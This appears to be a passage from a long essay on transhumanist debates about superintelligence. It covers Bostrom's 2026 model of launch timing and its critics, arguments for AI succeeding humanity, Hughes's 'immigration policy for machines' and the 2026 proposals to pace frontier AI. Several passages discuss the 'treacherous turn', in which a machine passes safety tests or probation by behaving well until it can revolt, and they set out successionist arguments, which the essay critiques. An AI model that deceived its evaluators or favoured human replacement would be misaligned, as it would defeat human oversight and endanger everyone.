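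The 2024 paper allows for some of this. According to a restatement by Globaia, an educational group, not everyone associated with the seven movements holds all the views, and many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these movements. Torres also argues that disagreements inside the bundle are relatively small. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet wide, with accelerationists and effective altruists about an inch apart and people who study AI's present harms three feet away. More recently, Torres has concentrated on whether people in the bundle would accept the replacement of humanity.

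Those distances depend on what the map measures. The next table separates hopes for the far future from policies on AI.

| Person | Hopes for a posthuman future? | Policy on the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | An international ban, with military force if necessary |
| Verdon | Yes | No slowing down |
| More | Yes | Liability and insurance, without a central agency |
| Buterin | Yes | Defensive technology, liability and an emergency pause |
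| Hughes | Yes | A public utility under democratic control |
| Torres | No | A moratorium, perhaps a permanent one |

The label predicts the middle column well but the last column badly. A legislator who knew only that someone was a "TESCREAList" could not guess how that person would want her to vote. On the most urgent question, Yudkowsky is closer to Torres than to Verdon, although he and Torres have different reasons.

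Shared intellectual origins explain why people with such opposed policies attend the same conferences, argue about the same scenarios and sometimes share donors. They also help explain why a few people founded companies to build AGI in 2010 or 2015, when most computer scientists thought the goal was eccentric. They explain much less about the present AI race. The companies have customers who would remain even if every longtermist donor withdrew, and investors expect profits. Governments want military and economic advantages, and the race includes Chinese companies that did not come from the extropian mailing list.

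Yudkowsky told the others in January that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is true of extinction, which none of the four wants, but less clearly true of More's complaint about deaths from ageing. People who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how much risk to impose on future generations to save people alive now.

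## 2026: whether longer lives justify building superintelligence soon

In the January 2026 debate, Max More counted deaths from ageing among the harms of not building advanced AI, but he did not calculate how much risk preventing them would justify. A month later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated what risk of extinction people alive today should accept for a chance of very long lives, and how long they should wait for safety research to reduce that risk.

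He takes a person-affecting view, so he leaves future generations out of the calculation. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics of the AI companies, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A person who refuses to play roulette is safe, so Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die within months without surgery. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He also has to decide when to have it, because waiting may bring a better surgeon but lets the disease get worse.

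Yudkowsky and Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is due to die eventually.

He is right that people are not safe in a world without superintelligence. But when a patient dies in surgery, his children and the hospital carry on, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could leave no survivors. Most of the objections to the paper rest on this difference.

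### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

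Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success brought only 60 years, because ageing turned out to be incurable, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life afterwards were twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%.

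The 97% figure depends on averaging a 97% chance of immediate death with a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which gives 42 years. Bostrom does not call that risk acceptable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a reader that the simple model shows only under what conditions launching raises life expectancy, and that it ignores many things that matter.

### How long to wait

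Waiting could make a launch safer. Suppose the risk *p* shrinks at a continuous rate *k*. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to a *k* of about 0.105. If the risk is 50% today, a year's wait has roughly these effects on the average person:

1. Research reduces the risk by about five percentage points. Each point is worth 1% of 1,400 years, so this gains about 74 years of expected life.
2. The person also gets to live through the year, which adds one more.
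3. One person in 40 dies during the year and misses a launch that offered an even chance of 1,400 years. This costs 17.5 years on average.

Waiting is clearly worthwhile at first. But as the risk falls, each further year removes fewer percentage points, and the people who die in the meantime miss better odds. The gains and costs balance when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀),

which is about 19% in this example. A risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year reaches 19% after 9.4 years, which matches Bostrom's table. The wait raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of today's people would die before the launch, however, and the rest would then face a 19% chance of being killed by it.

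| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, for opposite reasons. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, the work is nearly finished within two years. If it removes only 1% a year, a year of waiting at 50% risk gains about eight years of expected life and costs 17.5, so people might as well take their chances now. Long waits make sense when progress is slow but still fast enough to beat the death rate. (Bostrom's own table contains a slip, which a LessWrong reader found: for a risk of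 95% that falls 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. An average of 40 remaining years, spread evenly, means that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today are far from the ages when death is common, so few of them would die in the first decade of a delay. If 1% died in each year of waiting, the same reasoning would make the best launch date about 17 years away, with a risk of 8%, instead of nine years away, with a risk of 19%.

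### Impatience, better lives and the worst-off

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how each changes the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
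| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 21% |

The 3% discount weakens the case for haste more than its effect on this example suggests. It makes 1,400 future years worth only about 33 present ones, and 40 years worth about 18. The threshold in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it then drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore doesn't apply to anyone who cares much less about their own life in the year 2500 than about next year.

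Discounting shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it if superintelligence would make life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If life would be twice as good, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%.

The prospect of better lives favours launching superintelligence earlier, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become, because the same benefits would still be available a year later at lower risk.

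The last row reflects a common kind of caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. When Bostrom models this caution with estimates from health economics, the wait lengthens by less than two years.

The best launch date also depends on a person's age, health and wealth. By the basic formula, a woman of 85 with five years left should want a launch at once at 50% risk, while a man of 20 with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. He should want to wait even longer than the formula gives, since his risk of dying will stay low for decades. Poor and ill people, like the old, have less to lose and may not survive a delay. If we give extra weight to the worst-off, as many philosophers think we should, the best launch date is earlier.

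This would change if a full life were about 70 years and anything beyond it mattered little. The old would then have already had a full life, the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the recommended wait before launch would be longer. Bostrom thinks that view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live past 70, even in poor health, but it does not show that they would risk everyone else's lives to live longer.

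### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them.

In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is ready. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods of fastest progress and brings the risk down to about 20%.

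If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this scenario, speeding up would bring the launch forward by five years but raise the extinction risk from about 20% to 26%. At the actual death rate, about 310 million people would die in those five years, whereas six percentage points of extinction risk equal an expected loss of about 490 million lives. Acceleration is still the better choice in his model because he assumes a much higher death rate and gives extra value to starting a better life sooner.

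Bostrom also models developers who run safety tests during the pause and decide what to do as results come in. In the scenario above, if they start with no idea how dangerous the system is, testing delays the average launch by nearly two years and reduces the risk from 20% to 17%. In another, reassuring results allow a launch two years earlier at slightly higher risk. But he assumes that more dangerous systems fail the tests more often, whereas a machine would pass them if it behaved well until it was strong enough to revolt, as in his own "treacherous turn".

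A badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, it might discredit later pauses. It might also push the work into military projects or less cooperative countries, let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when work resumes, or never end. Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead to take precautions, since it ends when a rival catches up, but he puts the present lead at a few months, too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause that long would need government action or an agreement between rivals, which he trusts less. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance, but he denies that his models imply any particular policy.

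### The people who would never be born

Bostrom had planned to repeat the analysis with future generations included, but the paper was already long, and he warned that he might never do it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that ignoring future generations was a "deeply sociopathic" basis for a whole society's decisions. He asked readers to imagine earlier generations reasoning the same way. If an alchemist had offered everybody a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the offer would have passed the simple test, and if people had accepted it, we would probably not be here.

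Bostrom had already said in the same discussion that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He suggested that it might be one party in a "moral parliament", in which someone unsure about ethics gives weight to several theories. He told Habryka that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave them with debts. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone alive is happy.

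Habryka's distinction matters a great deal in practice. Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. So even mostly self-interested people should reject most of the haste if they care a little about what comes after them. A moral parliament would probably reach a similar compromise, because the party representing the living would lose fairly little from a decade's delay, while the party representing the unborn would gain an enormous amount.

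### Consent, and what people want

Bostrom's paper upset the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far. But he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

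Bostrom came closest to answering this point in a reply to Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who thought that the surgery comparison had a planner making the patient's decision. Bostrom said that a patient would normally make the final choice, and that an analysis of the risks can inform the decision regardless of who ought to make it. He also expects the processes that settle the matter will not be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate", so he is interested in how people might improve the outcome a little.

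That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but not of acting on it without people's consent. Doctors explain the risks of surgery and accept a patient's refusal, but launching superintelligence would affect everybody, including the 20-year-old man who, on Bostrom's own figures, would be right to refuse it for another 13 years. A vote would not fully solve this, since a majority could still risk the lives of a minority, but it would at least prevent one company from deciding alone.

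Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the models assume. He expects that most people, if offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the offer was crazy. He cites no survey, and people do accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits whenever they drive, though driving doesn't usually endanger everyone they know.

Kulveit argued that the calculation omits things people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and he left the wish for the world to continue to the analysis he had postponed. The cancelling argument is plausible for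 families, but it fails for the wish that humanity continue, because hardly anyone wishes as strongly for it to end.

### Whether superintelligence is the only cure

The case for haste rests on the assumptions that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and that little else would. In the simple model, doubts about the cure lower the threshold surprisingly little. If success had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and people otherwise got their usual 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%.

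The average is also 176 years if the cure is certain but only a tenth of people receive it. Several readers feared a similar outcome, with long lives for the rich. Nine people in ten would then risk extinction without benefiting, yet the risk would be equally worthwhile under the model. Bostrom's argument about the worst-off therefore depends on Hughes's old demand that everyone should have access. The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, although one reader thought a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently.

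A cure from another source would weaken the case much more. If people alive today had an even chance of reaching one without superintelligence, they could already expect about 720 years of life on average, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. A reader complained that Bostrom had modelled many rates of safety progress but never estimated the chance of such a cure. Bostrom did calculate that if superintelligence were ready now and the risk started at 50%, a cure that suddenly cut the death rate to 1/1,400 would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%.

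In his replies, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. If he is right that such progress would justify waiting, research like de Grey's also serves a purpose that its founders did not emphasise, because people who live longer lose less when AI is developed carefully.

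### A few long lives against many deaths

A more disturbing objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. A reader pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average is still 42 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% risk of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

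Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Choosing victims at random would give everyone an equal chance beforehand but leave people with extremely unequal lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He also pointed to the later models, in which extra years count for less. These replies show that a person could reject the massacre and still accept some risk of extinction. But the later models describe what risks one person should take with their own life, and do not explain when it is fair for some people to die so that others can live long lives.

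### Bostrom's earlier position

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking" from the caution of *Superintelligence*. The change is smaller than it looks. Bostrom has known since "Astronomical Waste" that the person-affecting view favours speed. Ageing then killed about 0.6% of the population a year, and at that rate the view justifies a delay of up to about 20 months to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. In the basic model of 2026, the same reduction justifies a delay of only about five months when the risk is low, mostly because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year.

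Bostrom changed which moral view he examined at length. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for that choice, because he published the half of the analysis that favours speed and postponed the half that does not. Bostrom also stated his conclusion more strongly in one copy of the paper than in another, though both are labelled version 1.0. In the copy on his website, he calls it "clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy. In the one on LessWrong, he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the conclusion depends heavily on the death rate, the discount rate and a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

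Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for going faster, regardless of its qualifications, and Bostrom admitted that this was likely. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, shared the abstract, including its warning about badly run pauses, in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the paper under a headline that ended "so we should go for it", although the line below added that a pause might make sense at the very end. Häggström most feared that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would take the paper as encouragement, but by November Amodei was proposing legislation to slow the leading companies down.

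## 2025 to 2026: whether machines may succeed humans, and who decides

In his calculations, Bostrom counts a superintelligence that kills everyone as a failure. A small group of technologists disagrees and holds that machines may rightly replace humanity, even if humans die out, a view called AI successionism. Most transhumanists reject it, but outsiders easily confuse it with what transhumanists hope for, because "posthuman" can mean either a person who has changed or a machine that was never a person.

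It helps to separate three outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to biological humans | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | They or their descendants change step by step until few or none remain as we are | Kurzweil, with his merger of people and machines |
| Coexistence | Some stay as they are and live beside posthumans or intelligent machines under shared laws | Hughes, with his common citizenship for all persons |
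| Replacement | Independent machines take over, and people fade away or die | Moravec, with his "mind children" |

### Mind children

Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, the year *Extropy* first appeared. He expected machines to become as complex as human beings within a century and then to surpass us. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but eventually the machines would seek their own fortunes and we would "silently fade away" like aged parents. Moravec thought we would lose little, because our artificial offspring could remember almost everything about us. He also imagined that people who wanted to keep up with the machines could have a robot surgeon transfer their minds to a computer layer by layer, while everyone else would be replaced.

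Parents do not usually die because they had children, and many hope their children will look after them, so comparing machines to children makes human replacement sound more natural than it would be. Machines that took the land and energy humans needed would kill people who might otherwise have lived on, perhaps for centuries if de Grey is right about ageing.

### The case for succession

The best-known advocate today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest award in his field, in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, he gave four reasons to expect succession:

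1. Humanity has no single government and no agreed view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AI or people augmented by AI would inevitably take over, so humans might be transformed rather than replaced. His first reason is the weakest, since governments with deep disagreements have still limited nuclear testing. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, treats the outcome as preventable and calls for people to "pull the emergency brakes pretty much immediately". Even if succession were inevitable, that would not be a reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death is not a reason to welcome death.

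Successionists therefore need a moral argument too. The best version starts from the premise, which many transhumanists accept, that a mind matters because of what it can think and feel, whatever it is made of. Machines might one day think and feel far more than we do. A universe full of them could then contain more of everything we value, and preferring humans just because they are human would be a prejudice. Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of this prejudice in 2015, calling him a "speciesist".

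Sutton compares AIs to children and thinks it is wrong to assume that we should be able to control them, according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also denies that anything about humankind is sacred. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as accepting our disappearance if we really were "holding the universe back" from being as good as it could be.

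Equal moral status for machines would not by itself justify replacing humans with them. If a machine has the same moral status as Anna, people must not mistreat it, but it has no right to kill her and take her house, even if it would enjoy the house more. Replacement is justified only if we should maximise total value in the universe regardless of who gets it. The same assumption leads from classical utilitarianism to the utilitronium shockwave. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

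Even a utilitarian should want to know whether machines are conscious before handing the future to them. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander lists consciousness first among the things he hopes successionists are considering. He contrasts a successor that continues something like our civilisation with a cloud of tiny robots that makes paperclips and has no interest in art or philosophy. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth ten times as much as ours if it were conscious, and nothing otherwise. A utilitarian who had to choose today would favour it at any probability of consciousness above 10%. But nobody has to choose today, and by the arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste", a thousand years of delay would lose almost none of the future's value, so a consistent successionist should be very patient.

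In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for the view that AI should replace humans. He argues that people who build AI and also think it may kill everyone feel a tension between their work and their wish to be good. Some relieve it by deciding that they are reducing the danger, and a few by deciding that our replacement would be good. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

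### What Thiel and Musk said

In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. He then said yes, but added that he wanted radical solutions to human problems, and described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural body into an immortal one. Many listeners found the pause alarming, but he had described people being transformed and surviving.

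Musk's position is harder to identify. He fell out with Page over the claim that digital life was the next step in evolution. Later, Michael Druggan, an employee of Musk's company xAI, wrote that if a "worthy successor" harvested our atoms to build data centres, we should "accept that fate". Musk quickly fired him, as Torres (2026) recounts in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*. But in October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over control. The psychologist Gary Marcus read the post as endorsing the replacement of humans. The post does give humans a minor role, but Musk did not mention anyone dying.

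### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar objected to the first of the three outcomes, transformation. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he accepted moderate enhancement but rejected radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond what humans can now do. He argued for what he called species-relativism, the view that what is worth wanting depends partly on what kind of being you are, so humans have no reason to want experiences that only a different kind of being could value.

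Agar applied it to four transhumanists. He argued against Kurzweil that uploading is a bad bet because it kills you if computers cannot be conscious, and if they can, you may still do well by declining. He argued against de Grey that people who stopped ageing would become terrified of accidents. Arithmetic gives this some support, since a one-in-a-million risk of death takes about 21 minutes off the expected life of someone with 40 years left, but about 12 hours off that of someone with 1,400 years left. The other two were Bostrom and Hughes. Agar feared that posthumans would come to see their interests as separate from ours and would dominate us even if they meant well.

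Bostrom had already answered an earlier version of species-relativism in IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. He appealed to his theory of value, which allows for goods that we could realise only as posthumans. Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, yet we feel no need to adopt their values. Bostrom agreed that nothing is valuable for us just because some posthuman would value it, so we can't know in advance from his theory whether any posthuman values are also ours.

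### Hughes on machine citizenship

Hughes argued with Agar for fifteen years and still thinks Agar was wrong about posthumans. But in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (2026), Hughes accepts much of Agar's argument as a case against superintelligent machines and the successionists who welcome them.

He rejects it for enhanced people because he sees no sharp boundary for them to cross. Eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants changed what bodies and minds can do without producing a species with separate interests. His example is a woman who gets a brain implant for dementia and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, but who is still someone's daughter and still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People also become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund.

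Hughes expects machine minds to arrive all at once, built for profit and opaque even to the companies that make them. He thinks they could also differ from us far more than any animal does, because evolution has produced only a small part of the range of possible minds. He therefore wants a "conservative immigration policy for machines". The democratic state would decide whether and how self-willed AI emerges, examine the values and behaviour of any machine with interests of its own, and extend its legal status as it earned trust. A machine could eventually become a citizen, but it could not start as one. Hughes notes the irony that he favours very open borders for human migrants. He argues that we already know what migrants need and fear, while the people building machine minds admit that they don't know what they are making.

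This modifies the theory of *Citizen Cyborg*, which based rights on being an intelligent person of any kind. Hughes now adds that a newcomer must be ready to live with others in rough equality under moral codes that both sides can understand. He also rejects Sutton's appeal to the good of the universe. He doesn't believe in moral facts independent of anyone's values, so for him the universe has no preference about who inherits it. He thinks morality should centre on the kinds of consciousness that create it, and so far we know only of our own.

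### Gradual and abrupt change

Hughes's distinction between gradual and abrupt change is weaker than his examples suggest. Small changes can produce a large gap if only some people make them. Suppose one group improves its abilities by 2% a year and another stays the same. No one in the first group ever makes a big change, but the group is twice as capable as the other after 35 years and about seven times as capable after a century. Agar's fear would then apply to people who had changed very gradually.

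The best protection Hughes offers against this is equal access. In an earlier article for Gizmodo, he predicted that unmodified people would divide the world into those who wanted everyone to have the technology and those who wanted to restrict it, rather than into humans and posthumans. That prediction is plausible for people who want enhancement and cannot get it. But equal access doesn't help those who refuse enhancement, such as members of a religious community, who would fall behind however cheap the treatments became.

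Machines are not clearly an abrupt change either. Companies release a somewhat better model every few weeks or months, and people have time to get used to each. The woman with the implant differs from a language model because she has a human body, a family and a past in common with her neighbours. These are better reasons to trust her than the speed at which she changed, and the objection about small steps would not undermine them as long as enhanced people kept those ties.

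Uploads are the hardest case for Hughes, because they begin as people with families but can copy themselves as machines can. A human migrant can cast only one vote, but an upload or machine could multiply its votes if every copy inherited its citizenship. In a country with ten million voters, the copies of a single new citizen would be a majority in less than a month if they doubled in number each day. Slow admission would not solve this without another rule, perhaps that all the copies share one vote.

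A probation period is also vulnerable to what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", because a machine seeking power could behave well until it gained citizenship. A machine could also gain control of banks or power stations without becoming a citizen. The immigration policy's success therefore depends on how well the state controls what companies build. If some machines are conscious, caution also raises a moral problem, because they could suffer for years before anyone gave them rights.

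### Would coexistence last?

Torres thinks the attention to AI successionism hides a more common danger. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) writes that most people in the TESCREAL movements want posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves, and would object to independent machines displacing them. But Torres argues that this too would end the human species:

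1. Posthumans would run science, the economy and politics, because the aim is for superior beings to be in charge.
2. Biological humans would then contribute nothing that posthumans needed.
3. They would still use land, energy and other finite resources that posthumans could put to uses they considered better.
4. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep them, and humans would soon die out.

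Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", which welcomes this result, from a "coexistence view", which accepts posthumans but wants humans to continue. Torres finds lasting coexistence "totally implausible", and so argues that people who hold the second view in effect favour extinction, whatever they intend. Torres counts Sam Altman among the extinctionists who are not successionists, because Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive.

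Supporters of coexistence can answer that keeping humans would take very few resources. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could capture the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving our planet alone. People already protect pandas and care for relatives who will never work again, so beings can sometimes survive without being useful.

Yudkowsky attacked a similar hope in 2024. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky argued that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Likewise, needing few resources protects humans only if posthumans care about us at least a little. It therefore matters whether humans are transformed or replaced. People who became posthuman might keep some affection for parents and friends who did not,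 whereas an alien machine might never have had any. Torres's fourth step assumes that the affection would vanish.

It might well fade after many generations. Humans protect some animals and have driven many others extinct, usually by taking their habitat. In 2013 Agar raised the related worry that beings with a higher moral status than ours might be justified in sacrificing us in an emergency, as many people think we may sacrifice animals for medical research.

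Torres is right that coexistence needs more defence than its supporters usually give it. But "extinction" covers two different events. *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anybody being killed if everyone freely became posthuman over several centuries, whereas it would be mass murder if posthumans starved the people who refused. Someone can welcome the first and want laws to prevent the second. A person who pursued the posthuman transition while admitting that no such law could work would deserve Torres's criticism.

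### Rule by a benevolent machine

People could also survive but lose control. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In its "Plan A", researchers take the time to make AI trustworthy, and people then willingly hand power to it. Scott Alexander, who helped with the plan, has written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Critics replied that "childhood" better describes life under such a machine.

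Some people who build AI see rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes. *Handing over humanity*, by the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), describes a researcher at a large AI company who did not prefer this outcome but could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and feared that everyone might die instead.

Torres claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people reject such futures, but cites no survey. The polling firm Blue Rose Research described several visions of an AI utopia to slightly more than 2,000 Americans, and Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that the respondents did not find these visions desirable. One poll in one country cannot show what people worldwide want, but it is evidence against the belief that people will want these futures as soon as they hear about them.

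### Who sets the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not yet ask for one.

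That resembles both Buterin's plan to build the means for a pause before anyone needs it and Hughes's 2007 call for global regulation. The signers did not say what kind of future the extra time was for, so people who wanted humans to stay as they are and people who hoped to become posthuman could both sign.

The US government was already deciding some of these matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. By September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

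That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rests on the same idea.

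In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead. He shares the transhumanists' impatience with disease, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he doesn't present his plan as transhumanist.

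Opponents of any slowdown say that it would kill people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths which AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, are "a form of murder". Extropians have long made the same complaint about the FDA, and More makes it about a pause. About 15 million people die in 90 days, the length of Amodei's wait. Even if AI would otherwise have saved all of them, the wait would save more of the people now alive than died because of it if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. Several such waits would need a correspondingly larger reduction. Opponents would have to argue that the waits reduce the risk by less than this, which could be true if rivals ignore them.

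David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Critics who want much more regulation have made a similar charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. He doubted that evaluators working inside a company could stay independent if they earned a fifth of what its employees did and might hope to work there. He noted that bank supervisors can do a similar job only because governments require their presence and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's turn to legislation partly answers this objection, but it still applies to who drafts the law and who pays the evaluators. Karpf's remedy is close to Hughes's belief in public control, and Sacks's suspicion of regulators is close to More's.

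None of these plans settles whether machines should succeed us. Musk welcomed Amodei's September proposal and wrote his post about the bootloader a few weeks later. Plan A proposes slowing down in order to hand over power safely. Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Hughes wants the democratic state to decide whether self-willed machines should exist at all, and Häggström wants most of humanity to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.
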